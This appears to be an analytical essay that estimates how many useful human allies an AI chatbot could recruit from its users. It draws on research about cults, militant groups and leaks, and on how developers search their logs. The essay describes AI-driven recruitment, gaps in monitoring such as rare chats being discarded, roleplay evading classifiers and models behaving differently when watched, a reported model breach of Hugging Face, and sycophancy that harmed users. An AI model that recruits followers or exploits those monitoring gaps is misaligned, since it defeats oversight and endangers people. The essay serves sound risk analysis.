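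For some purposes, an AI wouldn't need to keep followers for long. Buying equipment or sending money takes a day, and people in crisis can do both. The objection about short-lived loyalty doesn't apply to such tasks, and dropping the reliability fraction for them only doubles the worked cases, to 2 people in one and 3,000 in the other. Joe Alary, a 57-year-old from Toronto, lost tens of thousands of dollars while convinced that he was helping ChatGPT to build an advanced "AI brain", according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). He also became estranged from his family and friends, so they presumably noticed that something was wrong.

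## The record of human recruiters: do followers bring useful skills?

Case reports describe individuals, so they can't show what share of a following would be willing, skilled or reliable. Researchers have counted who joined churches, sects and militant groups, who left, and what the members could do. These counts give rough values for the last three fractions in the chain. However, these groups set out to recruit, which no deployed chatbot has done as far as anyone can tell, and they recruited mostly face to face.

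### Joining and staying

The Unification Church, a Korean religious movement whose members the press called Moonies, recruited few of the people who had agreed to attend its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than 1,000 of them to test the belief, held by many people in Britain in the 1970s, that the church could brainwash almost anyone. Barker's *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of her book on the study, 4% of the guests were still full-time members after two years.

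Of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined and 40 stayed for two years. If members left at a constant rate, about 80% of them would have remained after six months, compared with 50% in the two worked cases. The true six-month figure is probably lower, because people tend to leave such groups early.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reported much the same in the United States. Galanter tested people during a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, although both had similar beliefs. This fits the case reports, in which isolated users had nobody to contradict the chatbot.

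The 10% joining rate applies only to guests who had already accepted an invitation to a residential workshop, not to everyone the church approached. The guests therefore resemble users who keep returning to the subject of a chatbot's inner life more than they resemble typical users. Barker found fewer than 150 members in all of Britain, about one person in 370,000.

The public thought there were tens or even hundreds of thousands of Moonies, and when Barker gave the real figure on the radio, many indignant listeners contacted the station. Members spent long hours selling flowers and handing out leaflets, so passers-by saw them everywhere. In Helsinki, however, students told Barker that Finland had no Moonies, though she had drunk coffee with five of them half an hour earlier. Counts of devoted chatbot users that rely on who posts about their devotion could also be too high or too low, because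 a group's visibility is a poor guide to its size.

The church's members lived and worked among other believers, whom they would have lost by leaving. A chatbot's follower usually lives among people who don't share the belief, so an AI would probably keep fewer than 80% of its followers after six months. A chatbot is available at any hour, which may help it keep people, but the users in the case reports mostly gave up within two or three months.

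*The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) reports that the church's Western converts were disproportionately young, well educated and middle class. Matthew, one of the first members Barker got to know, had a good history degree from Cambridge, and she was puzzled that someone like him would give up his career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers. The church gave educated people work that anyone could do, so the number of graduates among an AI's followers would be a poor guide to how many of them would be useful.

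### From sympathy to action

Joining a church is legal and fairly safe. Militant groups show how many people will do something dangerous for a cause. *The Missing Martyrs* (Kurzman, 2011) asks why so few Muslims have joined groups such as al-Qaeda, which tell every Muslim that fighting is a personal duty. In the essay *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?*, adapted from the book, Kurzman estimates that these groups recruited at most about 100,000 people in 25 years, or fewer than one Muslim in 15,000. For the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he estimates fewer than one in 100,000.

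The usual slogan about AI uses the same share, which can support either side. The people Kurzman counted had joined a violent movement, which takes far more commitment than feeling loyal to one, and most of the population had never met a recruiter. A chatbot with the same success among a billion users would have up to 10,000 people willing to take serious risks. But the militants could point to real wars and deaths, and they appealed to a religion their audience already held, while an AI would have to create most of its own cause.

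Kurzman gives five reasons for the low numbers. Most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians. Much of the remaining support is soft, like a teenager's taste for gangster rap. Local militant groups compete for the same recruits, peaceful Islamic parties are far more popular, and attacks that kill Muslims drive supporters away. An AI seeking followers among chatbot users would face fairly similar competition. Somebody who believes that AIs deserve rights can campaign legally, and somebody who wants a devoted companion can get one from several companies without taking risks.

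The rate also changes with what a movement can offer. Hamas governed Gaza, and Kurzman mentions that its military wing had grown to about one in 100 residents. A few years after his book, Islamic State seized territory in Iraq and Syria and invited foreigners to live there. ICSR's *From Daesh to ‘Diaspora’* (2018) counts 41,490 people from 80 other countries who became affiliated with Islamic State. That is about one in 36,000 of the roughly 1.5 billion Muslims implied by Kurzman's figures.

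This is nearly three times his upper limit for the previous decade, although the two counts aren't directly comparable. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the 41,490 include people born in the territory. About 4,600 were minors, few of whom can have chosen to go. Even so, a place to live evidently attracted people whom videos and speeches had not. A chatbot has no territory to offer, so the earlier, lower rate is the better comparison.

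Kurzman's ratios measure the share of the whole population that acts, while the willingness fraction in the chain is a share of those who already believe. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, separate belief from action with two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to take it up. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at the bottom, then legal activists, then people who break the law, and terrorists at the top. Someone can be at the top of the opinion pyramid and the bottom of the action pyramid. They observe that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

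That leaves 1%, the same as the willingness fraction in the low worked case. Moskalenko and McCauley's later figures, in *QAnon* (2021), are lower still. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that spread online, so its following is a closer match to a chatbot's than a church's is. In a poll, 17% of American adults, which they put at about 36 million people, agreed that a group of Satan-worshipping elites was trying to control politics. By late February 2021, researchers had identified 56 QAnon followers who had committed a crime for the cause, including those who entered the US Capitol that January. That is about one in 640,000 of those who agreed.

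They also estimate that 75,000 American Muslims considered jihad a personal duty, while investigators linked fewer than 100 to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. Their inputs (3% of 2.15 million) give about 65,000, so fewer than one in 650 were linked to terrorism. The 3% is uncertain because the polls they cite asked only about 200 people each, so 3% is about six people.

The shares run from one in 100 to one in 640,000 mainly because the threshold for counting someone as holding a radical opinion differs so much. Agreeing with a strange sentence in a poll requires no commitment, and many of the 36 million may never have thought about it again. The 56 offenders are also an undercount, because police were still identifying people from the Capitol. All of these figures count crimes, whereas the chain also counts people who would only risk their money or their job. The 1% could well be too low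 for legal help that puts their money or job at risk, and the 30% in the high case looks far too high for anything illegal.

People also join violent groups whose ideas they don't hold. McCauley and Moskalenko list love, status, revenge and escape among the reasons. They cite research on 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, many of whom had friends or relatives already involved, and on foreign fighters in Iraq, most of whom travelled there in small groups. This makes an AI's task look harder, since a user alone with a chatbot has no friends going along. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) adds that people's sense of what the public thinks can discourage political violence. Expecting ridicule may similarly discourage a user from following an AI.

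Their example of Humam al-Balawi is less reassuring. He wrote in favour of jihad online for months and did nothing else. He became a suicide bomber only after Jordanian intelligence gave him an opportunity by sending him to Pakistan. Some believers who never act may never have had the chance. The users with Spiral personas were mostly asked to write and post, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if a chatbot had asked for more.

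### The sect with a science ministry

Some followers of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose members killed commuters with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, appear to have had useful skills. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated the sect that year, and the subcommittee's *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. The sect organised itself like a government, and its ministry of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members, including a number of skilled scientists.

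The head of that ministry had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel. The sect's spokesman had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had been an engineer at Japan's space agency. Aum's chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the sect had better research facilities than his university. Talented people can therefore join for practical reasons, and an AI that could offer researchers something they wanted might attract some who had no interest in worshipping it.

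If 300 of Aum's roughly 50,000 members worked in its science ministry, that is 0.6%. But 30,000 to 50,000 of the members were in Russia, and Japanese members held all the highest positions. The 300 would be 3% of the roughly 10,000 members elsewhere, who were mostly in Japan. The worked cases assumed that 0.2% or 1% of willing followers have a needed skill, so Aum exceeded the low case on either count and possibly the high one, although not everyone in the ministry was a scientist.

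Aum had to recruit these people actively. It had an agency for finding new followers, assets of about $1 billion, and yoga classes, bookshops and noodle shops where it met potential members. It also chose some recruits for their skills. Former members told the Senate staff that about 100 current or former members of Japan's armed forces had joined, although the armed forces admitted to only 20. The sect recruited some working-class members specifically for construction work. Its followers were therefore not a random sample of people who liked its teachings, and a following that grew by accident would probably include a smaller share of scientists.

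Aum had money, laboratories and scientists, but it achieved much less than it intended. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame unchecked fantastical thinking, an ideology that limited the sect's choices, and a capricious leader. According to Fox News, Richard Danzig and his colleagues, who interviewed senior members in prison, found many failures and setbacks, including one in which a devotee fell into a tank and nearly drowned.

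Aum Shinrikyo's incompetence reduced the harm it did but did not prevent it. Danzig concluded from this record that a group with enough time for trial and error can eventually succeed at something terrible. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, also found that repeated failure did not deter the sect.

Fantastical thinking would be a serious problem for an AI's followers too. Many of the users in the case reports were working on unworkable projects because the chatbot had encouraged them instead of checking their ideas. An AI that was trying to get something done could give sensible instructions, unlike Aum's leaders, but it would still depend on people who were drawn to it by a belief that sensible people tend to reject.

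The table puts the figures from human movements into the chain, using the susceptible shares from the two worked cases.

| Step | Lower estimate | People left | Higher estimate | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible, of a billion users | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would act at real cost | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Have a needed skill | 0.6% | 6 | 3% | 300 |
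| Still reliable after six months | 80% | 5 | 80% | 240 |

The range of 5 to 240 is narrower than the range of 1 to 1,500 in the worked cases, mostly because both columns use the same willingness fraction. The range may be too high, since the skill figures come from a sect that searched for scientists and the reliability figure comes from a church whose members lived together.

### Choosing from a larger pool

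If a movement can choose among its volunteers, the average volunteer's skill matters less. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a government, a terrorist organisation and people who might volunteer for it. In the model, people volunteer if the cause is worth more to them than what they would give up. Able and educated people usually have better jobs to lose, so most volunteers have low ability or little education. But the organisation screens the volunteers and picks the best.

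Researchers had found that terrorism was more common when the economy was bad, even though terrorist operatives were not especially poor or uneducated. The model explains both findings. In a recession able people have less to lose, so more of them volunteer, and the organisation can choose "better qualified" recruits, as Bueno de Mesquita put it (Harris Public Policy, 2019). Personnel records from Islamic State fit the model, since the group's more educated recruits were less likely to volunteer for suicide missions.

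A larger pool of followers helps even when their average ability stays the same. Suppose ability among volunteers follows a bell curve. The best of 100 volunteers will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If volunteers average one standard deviation below the general public, the best of the 10,000 will still be about 2.9 above the public's average. So even if followers are mostly unskilled, a large following could still include a few very skilled people.

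This advantage shrinks if the recruiter can't tell who is able. If the recruiter's judgement correlates at 0.5 with real ability, the person who looks best among 10,000 volunteers will on average be only 1.9 standard deviations above the volunteers' mean. A recruiter with perfect judgement would do better on average with only 100 volunteers, so in this example judging followers well helps more than having a hundred times as many.

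Forney's *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* studied how three militias in Sierra Leone judged their volunteers, and found that commanders with access to civilian information networks could screen them successfully. Heavy users tell a chatbot a lot about themselves, including things they have told nobody else, but it can't ask their neighbours whether any of it is true. Some users exaggerate or play a role, so somebody who says he is an engineer at a data centre may not be.

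Al-Qaeda's experience shows that screening a large pool of recruits can leave very few. US officials say that tens of thousands of recruits passed through the training camps in Afghanistan in the five years before September 2001. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the attacks, said in an interview that he had "scores of volunteers" but had trouble finding suitable ones who knew the West. Kurzman cites officials who say that only 19 hijackers took part because Mohammed could not find and send any more. The planners also dropped a second set of attacks because they lacked qualified people.

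The 19 attackers were fewer than one in 1,000 of the at least 20,000 trainees, which is less than half the skill fraction in the low worked case. They had to be willing to die and able to live unnoticed in the United States, so a much larger share would qualify for an easier task. But 19 people were enough to kill nearly 3,000, so the rarity of qualified people is little protection when a small team can do what a movement wants.

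Kurzman also describes what can happen without screening. Mohammed Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate of the University of North Carolina, decided in 2006 to attack students there. No organisation had recruited or trained him. He gave up on buying a handgun when he learned that three friends would have to vouch for his good character. He then drove a rented car into a crowd, injured nine people and phoned the police to give himself up. His education had not made him competent at this, and there was nobody to reject him or correct his plans.

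### Technical workers and hired hands

Chatbots might attract skilled people better than militant groups do, because many chatbot users are technical workers. But in Anthropic's study of Claude, conversations about software rarely had much potential for disempowerment, which suggests that programmers who use a chatbot all day mostly treat it as a tool. The users who might be devoted as well as skilled are the programmers who also confide in the chatbot, and nobody has published a count of them.

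Lopez found successful developers among the users with Spiral personas, and James, who spent $900 on a computer for ChatGPT, works in technology. These examples show that people with technical skills can be susceptible. They come from collections of striking cases, so they can't show whether programmers are more or less susceptible than other people.

For many purposes, followers hardly need any skill. Anyone with a bank account can pay for a server, and most adults can sign a lease, which is why both worked cases gave far more allies when the AI needed only a signature. The objection that followers lack skills is therefore strong mainly when the AI needs a specialist, such as an engineer.

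Such simple help doesn't require devotion either, as Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe since 2022 has shown. In October 2025 a London court jailed Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old Englishman, for 17 years for organising an arson attack on a warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, on Telegram, and other men carried out the attack in the hope of being paid. They didn't need scientific training or long membership of a movement.

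Earl's case shows that a distant sponsor can find people online who will commit a serious crime for money. It also shows the weakness of such helpers, because the police caught them. Aum kept many of its members' secrets for years, and its scientists could attempt projects that hired strangers could not. An AI with money could probably pay someone to do a single simple task more easily than it could inspire a follower to do it, so it would need followers less for the tasks that most of them could do.

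### Could an AI supply the missing skill?

An AI could also try to teach its followers what they need to know. If this worked, a willing person with no prior training might be nearly as useful as an expert, and the skill fraction would matter much less.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this idea in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on a series of biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

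Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

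So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had designed the trial expecting 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual completion rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence that the models gave no help at all.

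A 1.4-fold improvement would change little in the chain. It would raise the number of skilled people in the low case from two to about three, and even the top of the range would raise it to only about five. Guesses about willingness differ by much more than that.

The range of 0.7 to 2.6 should not be read as a limit on what today's models could do for a novice. The trial ended in August 2025, and since then models have become much more capable and users have had another year of practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do, and they note that specialised models already made fewer of the errors that had held participants back.

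The need for manual skill may last longer than the other obstacles. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because handwork is easier to learn by watching it. Participants who used the models more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check this, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Better models could correct more mistakes if users showed them their work, but a novice would still have to carry out each step by hand.

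Work on a computer has no such obstacle. James only had to paste in the commands ChatGPT gave him, and an AI agent could often do the same work without him. As models improve, a follower's technical knowledge should therefore become less valuable, while access should remain scarce. An AI can explain an engineer's job to anyone, but it can't give them the engineer's building pass or the years of employment that led a company to issue it.

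## Developers' records: what they have seen and missed

A company that runs a chatbot usually has a transcript of every conversation, including any in which the chatbot asked a user for help, whereas no outsider had a transcript of what Aum Shinrikyo's recruiters told each newcomer. The objection from correlated visibility starts from the company's access to these transcripts, and it applies even if the followers are sane, skilled and loyal.

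Copies of one model behave much alike, so if one copy asks a lonely user to rent it a server, others are probably doing the same. Once someone finds one case, investigators know what to search for, and the developer can then change every copy with a single update.

### How a developer searches its logs

Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so developers get AI models to do it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The system converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers. A model writes a title and description for each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. Analysts can browse the results without reading anyone's conversations.

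A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price a billion conversations would cost about $490,000, which a company with a billion users could easily afford.

Clio can also find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. Rob Wiblin guesses that an AI would get help through fairly innocuous requests. If it made thousands of similar ones, an analyst might notice them as a group.

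Rare behaviour is harder to find. An ordinary Clio run discards small groups of chats to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a test of Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a small group. If one chat in 100,000 involved recruiting, a sample of a million would contain about ten, which an ordinary run would discard. Anthropic drops this rule when it searches for abuse, and a few authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts.

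Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that something is absent. It also leaves out data from some organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep it. And a model might act differently when there are signs that somebody is watching, which would make clean logs less reassuring.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Followers can also expose an effort themselves. If each of n followers has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

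1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of exposure is 18% for 20 followers, passes 50% at 69, and is over 99% for 500. The table includes 5 and 240 followers because past human movements suggested that range for the number of useful allies.

| Followers | If each has a 1% chance | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 240 | 91% | 21% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
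| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

A small share of a large user base can be many people, but the more followers there are, the less likely they are to keep the effort secret. Five probably could, but ten thousand would almost certainly give it away unless each of them was extraordinarily discreet.

But users who refused to help would also know that the AI had asked. The lower of the two estimates from human movements gives five useful allies from 100,000 susceptible users. If the AI asked all 100,000 for help and 1% of them told someone, there would be 1,000 reports. Users who refused would have less reason to protect the AI than those who agreed.

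Turnover increases the number of people who know what the AI asked its followers to do, because those who drop out still remember. Suppose an AI has 100 followers at any time and each stays for eight weeks on average, roughly as in the case reports. About 750 people will have taken part by the end of a year. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 99.9% for the 750, compared with 63% for a fixed group of 100.

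A weakness of these figures is that they depend on p being known. Suppose there is an even chance that followers never talk and an even chance that each has a 2% risk of talking. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance that 500 followers all stay hidden rises from less than 1% to 50%. So someone who is unsure how discreet an AI's followers would be shouldn't put the chance of exposure at 99%, however many followers there are.

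### Grimes's model of leaks

The one well-known attempt to measure p is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which estimated it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies such as faking the moon landings would have taken too many people to stay secret.

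In his model N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. The chance L that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner brackets contain the earlier formula, which Grimes uses as the expected number of leaks per year. He assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, that it stayed secret for six years, and that by then the chance of exposure was at least 50%. This gives a p of about 4 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people, gives about 245 in a million. At the lower rate, the risk of exposure stays below 5% for five years if at most about 2,500 people know, and for ten years if at most about 1,250 do.

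For an AI with 10,000 followers, the lower rate implies a 4% chance of exposure within a year, and the FBI rate implies 60%. So Grimes's work doesn't support the assumption of 1% per follower, which is 40 times even his higher rate. But he deliberately chose figures that favoured the conspirators, and his cases involved government employees, many of whom had careers to protect. Chatbot followers have been much less discreet. The users with Spiral personas posted about them in public, Brooks wrote to security agencies, and Chail sent a video to about 30 people. We know about these people partly because they were conspicuous, but for a following like GPT-4o's, 1% looks too low if anything.

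The formula in the original paper was wrong for groups that change in size. It multiplied the current rate of leaks by the total time elapsed. If the conspirators were dying off, the calculated chance that the secret had ever come out could therefore fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published about five weeks later, adds up the rate over time instead. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change. Grimes reused the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

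In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader called the input values "completely unsupportable", and another pointed out that statisticians had published models in 1972 that allowed rates to change. The formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, even if everyone involved is certain to talk, because the expected number of leaks can't exceed one a year. The cap matters only for very large or very indiscreet groups, and 10,000 devoted chatbot users might be both.

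Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes Grimes's estimates of p for two errors with opposite effects. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes p too high because it leaves out the secrets that people kept, and nobody can count those. He also counted everyone who worked at an agency as a conspirator, which makes p too low. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, p would be 100 times higher.

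Hagen points out that a leak may change nothing. Before Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance, a technician at AT&T and two NSA employees had disclosed parts of it, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. A person who claimed that a chatbot was recruiting people might well be ignored too, since so many users already write to strangers about what their chatbot has revealed. But that person would have a transcript that the developer could check against its own copy, so a true report would be much easier to confirm than most leaks, provided that someone at the company reads it.

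### What OpenAI noticed in 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best evidence that a developer can act fast. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to withdraw the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about 24 hours and changed the chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, whether or not they wanted the change.

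OpenAI could have avoided the release. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more flattering, and it had no test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described that version as too sycophantic. It is apparently the update that Lopez suspects set off the wave of Spiral personas. If she is right, OpenAI withdrew one flattering version within days and restored the one that had been winning followers.

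The two versions probably had such different outcomes because many users found the April version ridiculous and immediately told OpenAI so. Someone who has come to love a chatbot has nothing to complain about, so a developer that relies on complaints will learn about irritating behaviour much sooner than about behaviour that wins people over.

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a rush of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A study that OpenAI had begun with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the previous autumn found emotional conversations among the heaviest users, some with pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. OpenAI's investigators were searching the logs for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The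 company therefore first heard about the problem from users' emails, even though the conversations were on its own servers.

Developers could have learned a good deal from their logs. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations, with Brooks's permission, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. In May 2025, Brooks had to learn the truth from a competitor's chatbot.

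It took even longer for anyone to describe the Spiral personas in detail. Lopez published her account in September, about five months after the wave began in early April. She had no access to logs, but she could recognise the cases because they were so alike, as the objection from correlated visibility predicts. A search of OpenAI's logs for the same vocabulary would presumably have found many more. If anyone at the company ran such a search, the result has not been published.

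Critics could fairly object that posts about spirals are a poor test, because they broke no obvious rule and a developer would be far more alarmed to find its model asking people for money or servers. But there would be far fewer such conversations to find. The response in 2025 was slow because developers weren't looking, which could happen with any behaviour they don't expect.

OpenAI made this mistake again in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since introduced small classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word. They are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and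 they add about 20% to the computing cost. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where it uses or sells them.

### What the later updates changed

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, with the largest drop, about 80%, for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated this from real conversations, judged by its own definitions, and compared the update with the August version of GPT-5. In a separate test, clinicians reviewed conversations about emotional reliance that OpenAI had chosen to be hard, and found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The difficulty of these conversations may explain why the improvement was smaller, even though GPT-4o was a worse model than the August GPT-5.

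Both figures measure what the model wrote, not how many users stopped being attached to it. If attachment fell as much as the undesired replies did, an 80% cut would leave a fifth of the susceptible users. The low worked case would drop from one ally to 0.2, and the high one from 1,500 to 300. The real effect could be much smaller, since people already devoted to a chatbot may stay devoted after it starts recommending that they see their friends.

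Outside researchers have also found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026, mentions a study from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. The number of followers GPT-4o attracted by accident is therefore probably a poor guide to how many a current ChatGPT model would attract by accident, and a worse guide to how many a model would attract if it tried.

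### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

On 15 April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update reached everyone, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures that would cover persuasion instead: the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, such as influence operations. The last two deal with people who misuse a model, so only the Model Spec would cover a model that sought followers for itself.

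The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A following that grows over several months might not meet the last condition, because the developer would have time to change the model.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks it is studying but does not yet track.

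Persuasion has not returned to OpenAI's framework so far. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but Constantin attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and to the hacking ability of a new model, Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

For a small following, the removal may matter less than it seems, because a persuasion test would probably measure an average effect, which is little guide to how one user in 100,000 would respond. Emotional reliance is closer to the problem, and OpenAI has included it in the standard safety tests for new models since October 2025. But those tests examine a model's replies to users who are already too attached, so a model could pass them and still be very good at winning people over.

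### Why a developer might see a problem and not act

In August 2025 OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it, although it already knew that the model had harmed some people. In October, the same month OpenAI announced the safer replies, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

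OpenAI would find it harder to shut down a model it only suspected of plotting than one it had caught. A chatbot in the early stages of gathering followers would do well on the measures that a company watches most closely, as does any chatbot that people love and return to every day. Some of its followers would also defend it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, Futurism found users who acknowledged that the model might be bad for their mental health and offered to sign waivers to keep it.

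False alarms also slow a developer down. As shown earlier, even a good test for a rare trait mostly flags people who don't have it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The same classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained fictional roleplay. Roleplay makes recruitment especially hard to detect, because a chatbot pleading for its freedom in a story writes much the same sentences as one trying to recruit a user.

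The first confirmed case would make it much easier to find others. If a general search for devoted users wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it would produce ten million false alarms in a billion conversations. If investigators instead searched for a specific request that they knew a model had been making, and that request appeared by chance in only one ordinary conversation in ten million, they would have 100 false alarms to read. Correlated visibility is therefore a weak protection until someone finds a case, after which it becomes a strong one.

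### Users who move elsewhere

A developer sees only the conversations on its own service, and devoted users have been willing to leave. Futurism describes just4o.chat, a service launched around November 2025 for "people who miss 4o". Users can import the memories ChatGPT stored about them and tick a box labelled "ChatGPT Clone". Under the terms of service, they accept the risks of psychological manipulation, social isolation and addiction. Other users have exchanged tips on making Claude and Grok talk like GPT-4o, and some have published kits for training other models to copy its personality.

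When a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see the whole history, because each has only the conversations with its own model. An update by one company also leaves the other's model unchanged. Open-weight models are even harder to oversee because anyone can download the files. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer has no log to search and cannot withdraw the copy.

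Moving a user to another model also has a drawback for an AI, because the new model may not share the old one's plans. An open-weight model could keep its follower and stay out of its developer's sight, but it would reach only the people who had chosen to install it, and the small-share argument depends on one model that already talks to a billion people.
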